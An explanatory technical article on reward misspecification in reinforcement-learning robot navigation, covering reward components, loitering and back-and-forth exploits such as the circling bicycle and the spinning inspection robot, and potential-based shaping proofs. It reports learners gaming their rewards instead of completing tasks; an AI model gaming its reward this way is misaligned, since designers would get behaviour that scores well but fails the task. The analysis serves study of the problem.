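# Reward misspecification in robot path planning: how hand-written rewards go wrong, and the use of formal task specifications instead

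## How a reward function tells a robot where to go

Reward misspecification in robot path planning is a mismatch between the reward a robot learns from and the task its designer wants it to perform. A robot that learns paths by reinforcement learning tries movements, receives a score after each one from a rule called the reward function, and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the highest total. Designers usually write this function by hand, adding points for getting nearer to a destination and deducting them for hitting things or wasting time. If the scores do not match the task, the robot can earn a high total and still never arrive, or arrive by a dangerous route.

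Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, give this as a reason to start from a formal statement of the task and derive the reward from it. The statement can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events ("visit A, then B, and never enter C"), or as an automaton, a finite set of memory states that records how far the task has progressed. This section first describes the usual hand-written reward, to show what a formal statement would have to fix.

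### The decision problem

Researchers usually model the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. For example, a delivery robot might work in a storeroom divided into a 6-by-6 grid of cells. It starts in one corner and its dock is in the opposite corner, five cells across and five up, so the shortest route takes ten steps.

A state is the robot's situation at one moment, which here is just the cell it stands in, so there are 36 states. The actions are the four moves: north, south, east and west. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for each state and action. On a slippery floor, "north" might move the robot one cell north nine times in ten and leave it in place otherwise. The reward is a number the robot receives at each step. The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with a reward now. "Markov"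 means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A state-based reward likewise depends only on the current state or transition.

A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. In the storeroom it can be a table with one move written in each cell. Even here there are 4³⁶ such tables, nearly 5 × 10²¹, so the learning algorithm improves one policy by trial and error instead of checking them all. An episode is one run, from the start to an arrival, a crash or a time limit. The rewards of an episode add up to its return:

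G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An arrival bonus of 5 received on the robot's tenth step adds 4.57 to the return if γ is 0.99, and 1.94 if γ is 0.9. Because the floor is slippery, the same policy earns different returns on different runs, so reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return.

The designer judges the result by a task metric, which is separate from the reward. *GLST* (Liang, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-legged robot to reach a series of goals in mazes and on stairs, and reports the share of successful runs and an efficiency score. A failed run scores zero, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took. A delivery robot that took twenty steps to reach a dock ten steps away would score 0.5.

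The reward used to train a robot and the metric used to test it can even define failure differently. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains a sidewalk robot in episodes that end at the first collision, which subtracts 200 points from the reward. Its benchmark counts a run as a success if the robot ends within a metre of the destination with fewer than three collisions.

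### The parts of a navigation reward

A recent reward for a robot moving among pedestrians, from *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026), shows the usual anatomy. The robot receives +5 for coming within 0.3 metres of the goal. It receives −5 for hitting a pedestrian or running onto ground it cannot cross, and the episode ends there. The remaining terms apply step by step:

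rₜ = 0.5(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.01 − 0.05 max(0, −vₜ) − 0.005 max(0, |ωₜ − ωₜ₋₁| − 0.7)

Here d is the distance to the goal, v the forward speed and ω the rate of turning. The two large numbers define the task, which is to reach the goal without hitting anything. The first term in the formula adds half a point for every metre the robot gets closer to the goal and subtracts half a point for every metre it moves away, so the robot gets some feedback long before it arrives. The constant 0.01 is a time penalty, and the third term discourages driving backwards. The last term encourages smooth steering by deducting a little for abrupt changes in turning rate while ignoring small ones. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar term to suppress steering that swings from side to side.

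In the reward that Liang and colleagues use, the terms for progress, collisions, time and exploration affect success the most. The exploration term deducts reward when the robot goes back over ground it has already covered. The deductions for sideways movement and jerky commands mainly improve the robot's gait.

The delivery robot earns a return of 9.25 under the pedestrian reward if it drives straight to the dock without slipping. This assumes that each cell is a metre wide, distance is counted in grid steps, the arrival bonus is added to the last step's progress, and γ is 0.99, a common choice. The backward and smoothness terms stay at zero. The arrival bonus contributes 4.57 and the progress term 4.78, while the time penalty subtracts about 0.10. So slightly more than half of what the robot earns on a perfect trip comes from the progress term, which was meant to help it learn.

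Other designers use much the same components with very different weights. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists arrival, collision and time as the essential components in the literature and notes that their weights vary. In the pedestrian reward, the collision penalty is as large as the arrival reward. It is one and a half times as large (−30 against +20) in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026), and a tenth as large (−200 against +2000) in the sidewalk reward of He and colleagues. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) sets +1 for arriving, −0.5 for hitting a person and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle. *EIDA* (2026) omits the time penalty and uses only arrival, collision and progress.

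The guidance towards the goal also comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. A progress term depends on how much nearer the robot has just moved, while a closeness term depends on how near it is. He and colleagues use a closeness term, so at every step the robot receives a larger reward the closer it is to the goal, whether or not it has moved.

### Why designers add dense terms

Rewarding only arrival would be simpler. That is a sparse reward, which the robot receives only when it succeeds or fails. The robot receives a dense reward, such as the progress term, on most steps.

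Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an untrained robot rarely receives one. At the start of training, the delivery robot moves more or less at random. The chance that its first ten moves follow one of the 252 shortest routes is 252 in 4¹⁰, or about 1 in 4,200. The room is small enough that the robot will still reach the dock after about 170 moves on average, if moves into a wall leave it in place. If the same room is divided into a finer grid of 60 by 60 cells, the average rises to nearly 40,000 moves, while the shortest route is only 118. Under the pedestrian reward's limit of 180 steps per episode, practically every attempt on the fine grid would end before the robot had received any reward, so it would have no basis for preferring one policy to another. Balakrishnan and colleagues make the same point about long tasks in general, where learning slows considerably and may become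 infeasible.

With a progress term, the robot earns a reward from its first step towards the dock. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this reason for adding small rewards to a large one. Its robot, a car-like vehicle stuck in a narrow dead end, earns 500 for getting out. It also earns small rewards for moving, for turning and for speed towards the exit, partly to make the reward less sparse and partly to stop the vehicle from freezing.

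Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. One restricted form, potential-based shaping, is proven to leave the best policy unchanged. Most hand-written terms have no such proof, and each gives the robot one more thing to maximise besides the task.

### When the reward and the task disagree

A reward is misspecified if one policy can earn a higher return than another but be worse at the task. Behaviour that earns high reward through this mismatch is called reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 review of rewards for self-driving cars, Knox, Allievi and colleagues object that both names unfairly blame the learner, which has correctly maximised the reward it was given.

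*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a stricter definition. It treats the designer's expectations as limits on how often the robot should visit certain states, such as zero visits to the cell where a person is standing and more than zero to the dock. The designer chooses a reward that they believe will keep the robot within those limits. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the real robot breaks any of them.

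Under this definition, the error lies in the designer's beliefs about the robot. In the paper's example, a robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the designer has mixed up which is which. Any reward that looks right to the designer therefore sends the robot to the unsafe state. Tuning the reward values more carefully doesn't help until someone corrects the belief about the switches.

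The strict definition, however, considers only optimal policies, and learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum. A reward whose optimal policy is good may still rank a suboptimal policy that crashes above one that halts harmlessly. The broader definition covers those cases too.

### Three causes of the same failure

Suppose the delivery robot still never reaches its dock after a long training run. There are at least three possible explanations, and they can look the same from outside.

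One problem is a wrong optimum, where the best policy under the reward is not what the designer wanted. For example, a designer worried about scraped shelves might add a deduction of 1.2 for every step beside shelving. If all ten steps of every shortest route run beside shelving, the return of the direct trip drops from 9.25 to −2.22. A robot that stands in its starting corner for 180 steps incurs only the time penalty, for a return of −0.84. Standing still now has a higher return than making the delivery, so a learner that settles on it has optimized the reward correctly.

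Another problem is that a robot can get stuck while learning. Without the shelving penalty, the delivery is again worth 9.25 and standing still −0.84, but a robot that is still learning will fail some trips. If each failure is a crash on the first step, with a penalty of 5, the robot must complete about three trips in ten before trying scores better on average than standing still. A robot that mostly crashes early on may settle into not moving and never discover that deliveries score higher. Knox and colleagues report that designers raise this trap as an objection to large collision penalties. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) describes a similar trap, in which a robot saves energy by standing still and never learns the task.

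The remaining explanation is that the state lacks the memory the task requires, so no reward based on that state can express the task. Suppose the robot must fetch a parcel from the end of a dead-end aisle before going to the dock. It has to pass through the aisle's entrance twice, going in without the parcel and coming out with it. If its state is only the cell it stands in, the state is the same on both visits, and a table with one move per cell gives the same move both times. The robot therefore either never enters the aisle or never leaves it. No choice of rewards for the cells fixes this, but including in the state whether the robot has the parcel does. An automaton is a systematic way to add this kind of memory.

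A designer can tell whether the reward favours the wrong behaviour or the learner is stuck by comparing two returns, one for the behaviour the robot shows and one for the behaviour the designer intended. Both are computed with the reward and discount factor used in training. Knox and colleagues recommend building the second trajectory by changing the observed one only as much as needed to remove the fault. If the faulty trajectory has the higher return, the reward is misspecified. With the shelving penalty, standing still has a return of −0.84 and the delivery −2.22, so the designer should fix the reward. Without the penalty, standing still has the same return but the delivery's rises to 9.25, so the designer should try more training or a better algorithm.

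A faulty trajectory that outscores the intended one shows that the reward is flawed, but the reward may still be flawed when the intended trajectory scores higher, because a third trajectory that the learner hasn't found yet might beat both. On a slippery floor, a single run may be lucky, so the comparison needs averages over many runs. The test also doesn't detect missing memory. The trip into the aisle and out again may well have the higher return, which would suggest that the learner is stuck, yet no amount of training will produce that trip. Memory is missing if the right move in some state depends on what happened earlier.

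Freitag and colleagues trained a simulated mobile robot with two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3. The robot earned 10 for reaching its goal, a small reward for progress, and further rewards for driving smoothly, keeping a set speed and staying near a planned path. They trained it either on the full reward from the start or in two stages, adding the driving-style terms only after the robot had learned the task. Averaged over both algorithms, the success rate was 52.4% with the full reward from the start and 65.8% with two stages.

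The SAC learner seems to have been stuck, since average reward rose along with success in the two-stage version, so a better policy had been available under the same reward. With TD3, the problem looks more like a reward that favours the wrong policy, a difference that success rates alone would not show. The two-stage version was at least as successful as ordinary TD3 but had a slightly lower average reward, because ordinary TD3 made gentler movements and took slightly longer over its episodes. The evidence is thin, with three training runs per setting, and average reward is only a rough substitute for return when episodes differ in length. A further trial showed more clearly that a single change of weight can produce a wrong optimum. When the researchers let the arrival bonus shrink along with the other task terms, pursuing the driving-style terms alone became the better policy for SAC.

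Published work often omits the numbers needed to tell whether the reward or the algorithm caused a failure. Knox and colleagues examined in detail eight self-driving papers whose rewards included shaping, and only three reported the return of the learned policies. The others gave measures such as collision rates, which are not enough to distinguish between the two causes.

### The same problem in classical planning

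Robots navigated long before they learned to do so by trial and error. A classical planner has a map and a model of how the robot moves, and it searches for the path with the lowest cost. The cost function serves as a reward function with the sign reversed, and Knox and colleagues treat designing one as equivalent to designing the other.

The resemblance can be very close. *HALO* (2025), which learns a reward from human preferences, also describes a hand-written reward for comparison. This is the negative of a weighted sum of distance to the goal, heading error, closeness to obstacles and abruptness, calculated by simulating each possible command a short way ahead. The dynamic window approach, a standard local planner, chooses commands in much the same way, and Vaglio and colleagues note that planners of this type also need hand-tuning. A shelving penalty that is too high would keep such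 a planner in its corner, as it does the learner.

The fault is easier to find with some planners than with a learner. A learner has to discover by experience what its moves lead to, and it may stop too early, so a bad path doesn't necessarily mean the reward is wrong. If a planner is proven to find the lowest-cost path on the map and still returns a bad one, the cost function or the map must be wrong. Planners that look only a short way ahead have no such guarantee, so comparing the intended path with the observed one is as useful for them as it is for a learner.

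## Rewards a robot can collect repeatedly without arriving

The progress term in the pedestrian reward subtracts half a point for every metre the robot moves away from its goal. A designer focused on encouraging approach can easily leave that deduction out. The robot can then back away without penalty and earn the reward again each time it approaches. Rewards for facing the goal, moving or being close to the goal can fail similarly, because the robot can keep collecting them without finishing the task.

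### Stepping back and forth

Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for each step that brings it closer to the dock and loses nothing for a step away. Arriving earns 10 more and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps. Without slipping or discounting, the direct trip earns 20, with 10 for its ten steps and 10 for arriving. A robot that steps out of its starting corner and back for the whole episode gets closer on every second step, so it earns 100.

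Raising the arrival bonus only partly solves the problem. With a bonus above 90, the direct trip earns more than stepping back and forth for the whole episode. But a robot that can see how many steps remain could step back and forth for 190 steps and then drive to the dock, arriving on the last one. It would earn 95 more than the direct trip, however large the bonus. Its success rate would be perfect, so only a measure of time or path length would reveal the problem. It would get 0.05 out of 1 on the efficiency score that Liang and colleagues use.

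The same reward function can be sound or broken depending on the discount factor γ, because discounting reduces the value of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, the direct trip has a return of 18.7, compared with 43.5 for stepping back and forth. At γ = 0.9, the direct trip has the higher return, 10.4 compared with 5.3. The two returns are equal at a γ of about 0.97.

Lowering γ is a poor fix, though, because it also shrinks the value of distant goals. In the finer 60-by-60 grid, where the dock is 118 steps away, an arrival bonus of 10 adds less than a ten-thousandth of a point to the return from the start at γ = 0.9. If γ stays at 0.99 and there is no time limit, the bonus has to be about 49 before a robot next to the dock earns more by entering it than by stepping away and back forever.

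### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In the classic case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish article for general readers, describes the balancing stage. The learner received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

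To teach a learner to ride a bicycle to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. According to their description, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and such behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

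A bicycle can't reverse, but it can repeatedly approach a goal and move away from it by riding in a circle. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the other half. The bicycle earned reward for getting closer and lost none for moving away, so it gained reward on every lap.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every step that doesn't reach it gives −1. Adding 3 for each step toward the goal raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while a step back still gives −1. Each trip forward and back therefore gives a total of 1, and without discounting or a time limit, repeating it enough times yields more reward than reaching the goal.

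Later retellings of the bicycle case change the cause. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the bicycle rides in small circles and earns reward for moving near the goal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, another set of lecture slides, blames a reward for balancing: the bicycle keeps collecting it by circling, and turning towards the goal would risk a fall. Both failures are possible, but they need a different remedy from the original. A deduction for driving away from the goal would have removed the net reward from the original circles, but a bicycle rewarded for staying upright would still earn reward by continuing to ride.

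*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also describes a case, credited to Ng and colleagues (1999), in which a soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. If each new contact counted as another touch, vibrating would let the robot break contact and earn the reward again.

Parr explains that the accumulated reward for touching the ball exceeds the reward for scoring, and that the two are hard to balance. For example, if a touch earned 1 and a goal 100, a robot touching the ball five times a second would earn the equivalent of a goal every 20 seconds. Neither retelling gives the actual values, so the size of the imbalance is unclear.

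### Staying where the reward is good

With a closeness term, the robot doesn't even have to move back and forth. It can stop near the goal and earn the reward at every step. If it earns c per step in this way, its return is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

If a robot can loiter forever for a net reward of c per step, after subtracting any time penalty, loitering has a discounted value of c/(1 − γ). This is 100c at γ = 0.99 and 10c at γ = 0.9. A robot that could arrive on its next step does better by loitering if c/(1 − γ) exceeds the value of arriving. If arrival is worth 10 and γ is 0.99, any c above 0.1 is enough.

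The same condition determines whether the robot gains by waiting one more step. Waiting earns c now and reduces the value of arrival from B to γB, so the robot gains if c is greater than (1 − γ)B. If nothing has changed by the next step, it gains by waiting again, and so it never arrives. A time limit of T steps multiplies the value of loitering by 1 − γᵀ, which is 0.87 for 200 steps at γ = 0.99.

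The condition assumes that the episode ends on arrival. If the episode continues and the robot keeps earning at least as much at the goal as it would nearby, it gains nothing by staying outside it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a related problem in driving. Rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane helps it learn quickly to keep to the road, but combining this with the usual safety rewards can leave the car following slow traffic indefinitely. The car can stay centred behind a slow vehicle, but it has to leave its lane to overtake. The survey calls this behaviour a local optimum, so training may have settled on it even though another policy would earn more reward.

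### Testing two published rewards

He and colleagues trained a sidewalk robot with a closeness reward that could, in principle, lead it to loiter. The reward is the sum of two terms of the form 1 − tanh(d/σ), where d is the distance to the goal in metres and σ sets how quickly the term fades with distance. Each term falls from 1 at the goal towards 0 far away. One term uses σ = 10 to guide the robot from a distance, and the other uses σ = 2 for the final approach.

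A metre from the goal, the two terms add 0.90 and 0.54, for a total of 1.44 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, loitering there forever is worth 144, while arriving earns 2,000 and ends the episode. He and colleagues also include a small term for moving in the right direction. Even if that term added its full value of 2 per step at that distance, loitering would be worth only 344, so the reward passes the test easily.

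It passes because the arrival bonus is so large. The closeness terms add up to at most 2 per step, for a discounted total of at most 200 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 that limit would be 2,000, as much as the robot gets for arriving. A designer who raised γ to make the robot plan further ahead would therefore need to check the bonus again.

The margin is much narrower for the car-like robot in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At every step it receives

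|v| + |ω| + v cos θ

where v is its speed, ω its rate of turning and θ the angle between its heading and the direction of the exit. The term v cos θ is harmless here, because the robot loses as much by driving away from the exit as it gains by driving towards it. The other two terms are positive whenever the robot moves or turns, in any direction.

The robot's maximum speed is 1, and at that speed the steering limit and wheelbase given in the paper allow a turning rate of up to about 3.58. The robot could therefore earn up to 4.58 per step by driving back and forth along a short arc with its wheels fully turned. At γ = 0.99 this is worth 458, compared with 500 for reaching the goal. Raising γ to 0.991 would make driving back and forth worth more than reaching the goal.

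The comparison also assumes that the robot always escapes. On layouts it had not seen, the trained robot escaped in about 72% of trials, so the expected value of the 500 reward is about 360. It also touched obstacles about five times per episode on average, and the reward deducts 100 for a collision. At those rates, driving back and forth would earn more if the robot had room to do it without hitting anything.

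The paper describes the movement terms as small and the collision penalty as far greater than any gain from them. That is true of a single step, but a robot collecting movement rewards at the maximum rate makes up the penalty in 22 steps, and an episode can last 500. Still, the trained robot usually escaped, so it had not settled into collecting these rewards indefinitely. It may have lacked the space to do so, or the learning algorithm may never have found that policy.

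### The inspection robot that turned on the spot

Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Sight Over Site*, saw a robot exploit a reward of this kind. They trained it in simulated buildings to move to a place from which it could see a given target, such as a display it had to read, and later ran the policy on a real four-legged robot. An episode ended in success when the target came into view, and the robot received a reward of 10. It received −10 for a collision or for failing to see the target within 100 steps.

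The other terms applied at every step before the last. The robot gained 2.5 for each metre it moved closer to the best viewpoint, lost the same amount for each metre it moved away, and received a time penalty of 0.05. It also received a reward for facing the target, equal to 0.2 times the cosine of the angle between its heading and the target's direction. If it faced away, the cosine was negative and was not scaled down. Kuhlmann and colleagues scaled down the positive values so that the robot would not prioritise facing the target over navigating safely.

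During training, the robot often turned back and forth on the spot until time ran out. Kuhlmann and colleagues attribute this to the reward for facing the target, which the robot could keep earning without going anywhere. Walls and furniture could hide the target, so the robot could face it without seeing it. Small turns lost little reward, since a robot pointing 20 degrees off still earns 94% of the full amount. Spinning all the way round would have lost the robot about a quarter of a point per step on average, because the deduction for facing away from the target was larger than the reward for facing it. That may be why the robot swung from side to side instead.

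A robot that stands still facing a hidden target for the whole episode earns 0.15 per step after the time penalty. This comes to 14.85 over 99 steps, and the penalty for running out of time reduces it to 4.85. A quick success earns about 15 in total, since the best viewpoint was 2.1 metres away on average. Success therefore earns more, and the robot seems to have been stuck in training. If its failed attempts end in early crashes at −10, it has to succeed in about 60% of all attempts before moving earns more on average than standing still.

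This result depended on the time limit. Without it, at γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.15 per step would be worth 15, more than the 10 for seeing the target.

Kuhlmann and colleagues responded by adding a penalty of 0.5 for every step at which the robot was within about 9 centimetres of each of its last three positions. Standing still and facing the target then loses 0.35 per step, for a return of about −43 if the robot does so until time runs out. The robot could avoid the new penalty by walking in small circles, but it would lose reward for facing away from the target half the time. They report that the penalty was particularly effective in getting the robot out of places where it would otherwise have stayed.

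With the penalty, the robot found its target in 81.5% of test episodes in unfamiliar simulated buildings where collisions were not allowed. Kuhlmann and colleagues give no success rate without the penalty, so the size of its effect is unknown. The penalty also means that a robot that stands still for a whole episode loses about four times as much reward as one that crashes immediately, which could encourage a robot that rarely succeeds to crash.

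### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to fix a reward for approaching the goal is to penalize retreat, as the pedestrian reward does. The distance reward in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* environments, a set of simulated navigation tasks, has the same form. Without discounting, these rewards add up over an episode to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever path the robot took. With this kind of reward in the storeroom, stepping back and forth earns nothing, and the direct trip still earns 20.

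With discounting, the robot still gains slightly from stepping forward and back, because it earns 1 for the step forward and loses only 0.99 for the step back. Over 200 steps, the total gain is less than half a point. Potential-based shaping removes this gain, and Wiewiora (2003) describes it as guaranteeing that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping.

Penalizing retreat also penalizes necessary detours. If the robot has to back out of an aisle to get around a shelf, it loses reward with every step until it has passed the shelf. The penalty also doesn't stop the robot from repeatedly collecting separate rewards for being close to the goal or facing it. A designer could make those rewards depend on change as well, for example by rewarding a turn towards the goal and penalizing a turn away by the same amount. A robot that stands still facing the goal would then earn no further reward.

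Another remedy is to give each reward only once. The delivery robot could earn a point only when it gets closer to the dock than it has been before in that episode. Stepping back and forth would then earn 1 point in total, and the robot would lose no points on a detour. But the reward now depends on the robot's closest distance so far, so it is no longer state-based unless the state includes that distance. With 11 possible closest distances for each of 36 cells, the table of moves could need up to 396 entries.

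Less extra memory is needed when there are only a few rewards to track. Klassen describes an experiment in which a robot has to pick up numbered flags in order, and the state records which ones it already has. For the soccer robot, one additional yes-or-no value would be enough to reward only the first touch, but if the robot then lost the ball, it would receive no reward for getting it back.

Ending the episode sooner limits how much reward the robot can collect. In the storeroom, with no penalty for retreat, a limit below 40 steps makes stepping back and forth worth less than the direct trip. But most early attempts would then end before the robot reaches the dock, making the arrival bonus a sparse reward again. A short limit also cuts off slow routes that would have succeeded.

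When a robot is rewarded for closeness to the goal, the designer can let the episode continue after arrival and make the reward per step highest at the goal. The robot then earns the most by getting there and staying. However, it has to learn to hold its position, and it spends much of its training time standing at the goal.

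## Potential-based shaping and the limits of its guarantee

With discounting, deducting reward for retreat still leaves the delivery robot a small profit from stepping back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that removes this profit. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising that state is. On top of the task reward, a move from s to s′ then earns

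F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the return. They proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. Even a potential that is wrong everywhere doesn't change which policy is best.

In the storeroom, a natural potential is minus the distance to the dock in steps, which is −10 in the starting corner and 0 at the dock. At γ = 0.99, the first step towards the dock gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and the step back gives 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90.

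### Why the best policy stays the same

One way to prove the theorem is to add up the shaping rewards along a trajectory, as Grześ (2017) does in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, they contribute

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. After N steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the robot carries on forever, the first term goes to zero. If the episode ends, we assume for now that the last state's potential is zero. Either way, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

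For the delivery robot, this amount is 10. Suppose the only task reward is 10 for arriving, and there is no time limit. The direct trip has a return of 19.1, with 9.1 from arriving and 10 from shaping. Stepping back and forth forever has a return of 10. Under the reward that ignored retreat, stepping back and forth had the higher return.

A single trip forward and back from the corner earns 1.09 − 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.20, but this is reward the robot would have collected anyway, received early. Once back in the corner, it still has 10 to come, but two steps later than before, so that 10 is now worth only 9.80. The total is 10, the same as without the loop.

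Klassen presents the original proof, which works state by state. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest average return the robot can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the possible next states and max picks the best next action. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

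Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This equation has R + F as its reward and Q* − Φ in place of Q*, so it is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Because that equation has only one solution, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the optimal value of every action in s. Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the best action stays the same. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

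### What can go wrong with any other term

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If no potential can produce a given shaping term, then for some environment and task reward, every policy that is optimal with the term is suboptimal without it.

For example, suppose two aisles of equal length lead to the dock, and the task reward favours the right aisle by 0.1, perhaps because fewer people walk there. If a hand-written term adds 0.2 more to the return in the left aisle than in the right, the left aisle becomes optimal. Potential-based shaping could not cause this, because it adds the same amount to the return of any two routes of equal length between the same two cells.

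The converse guarantees only that a shaping term without a potential changes the optimal policy in some environment. The sidewalk robot's closeness reward has no potential, yet it passed the loitering test by a wide margin. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the converse also depends on an assumption about which transitions are possible, an assumption that later work weakened. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one given task. Terms without a potential are therefore not necessarily wrong, but the designer has to check them in the environment at hand. This includes bonuses that the robot can collect only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such bonuses can still change which trajectory scores higher.

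### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed why this kind of shaping can speed up learning without changing the result. The proof is for Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a table with an estimate of future return, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. After every move, the learner corrects that move's Q-value by a fraction of the error in the estimate.

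Consider two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) already added to every entry for state s. After the same move, with task reward r, their errors are

with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

with Φ in the table: r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

These are equal, so both learners make the same correction and their tables differ by exactly Φ throughout training. Nearly all learners choose actions by comparing the entries within one state, where the difference is the same for every action. The two therefore behave identically when given the same experience.

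So a potential works as a first guess at the values in the learner's table. If the table starts blank, the delivery robot has no guidance until it happens to reach the dock, and then the value of reaching it spreads back one cell at a time. If the table starts with distances, the robot needs to try a move only once to see whether it leads somewhere better or worse. A bad potential leaves the optimum unchanged, but the learner may take far too long to reach it. Wiewiora cites earlier results in which a learner with starting values that are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. With optimistic values in a predictable environment, the time is only polynomial.

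The ideal potential for each state is the best return achievable from it, because the agent then only has to learn which actions do worse than the best one. Klassen describes a grid in which each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, and every step gives a reward of −1. A reasonable estimate of the return from a state in this grid is −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal, and Ng, Harada and Russell used this estimate as a potential.

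Even the ideal potential doesn't always help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave it to a learner on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the starting Q-values. When these were all 1 or all −1, the learner failed to converge within 100,000 steps. When they were all 0, it converged fast but took a long time to settle, and when they were all 0.01, it converged fast and settled as well.

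The reason is that this potential makes the shaped reward exactly zero for the best action and negative for the others. If the table starts well above zero, every untried action looks better than the best one, so the learner has to try them all, possibly many times. If the table starts well below zero, any poor action the learner tries first can look like an improvement, and the learner keeps repeating it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) reports similarly uneven results in other work, where potentials taken from the learner's own value estimates helped in some environments and slowed learning in others.

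When a learner stores its value estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends initializing the table with the potential instead of adding shaping rewards. A neural network has no table entries to set, which is one reason shaping remains useful for robots.

### When the episode ends somewhere else

The proof that sums the shaping rewards assumes the last state has zero potential. If it doesn't, γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over. This term depends on where the robot ends up, so it can change which policy is best.

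Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot a potential of 2 for every step it is closer to the dock than the starting corner is. The potential rises from 0 in the corner to 18 in the cells next to the dock. Knowing that the episode ends on arrival, the designer sets the potential of the dock itself to zero. But episodes also end after 20 steps, and there the designer leaves the potential alone. Arriving earns 10, and γ is 0.99. Two policies then compare as follows:

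- Driving straight to the dock has a return of 9.1. The shaping rewards add up to zero, because the potential is zero at both ends of the trip.
- Driving to the cell next to the dock and pushing against the wall until time runs out has a return of 0.99²⁰ × 18, or 14.7, all of it left over from shaping.

The robot earns a higher return by never arriving. If the potential is also set to zero at the time limit, the waiting robot loses its 18 points on the last step, so its return falls to zero and delivering is again the better policy.

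In Grześ's example, one exit is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. A robot one step from both earns 1,000γ at the worthless exit and 100 + 10γ at the good one, so it prefers the worthless exit for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move, but that only moves the problem to the states just before the exits. Setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit, solves the problem. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes where the robot passes through it.

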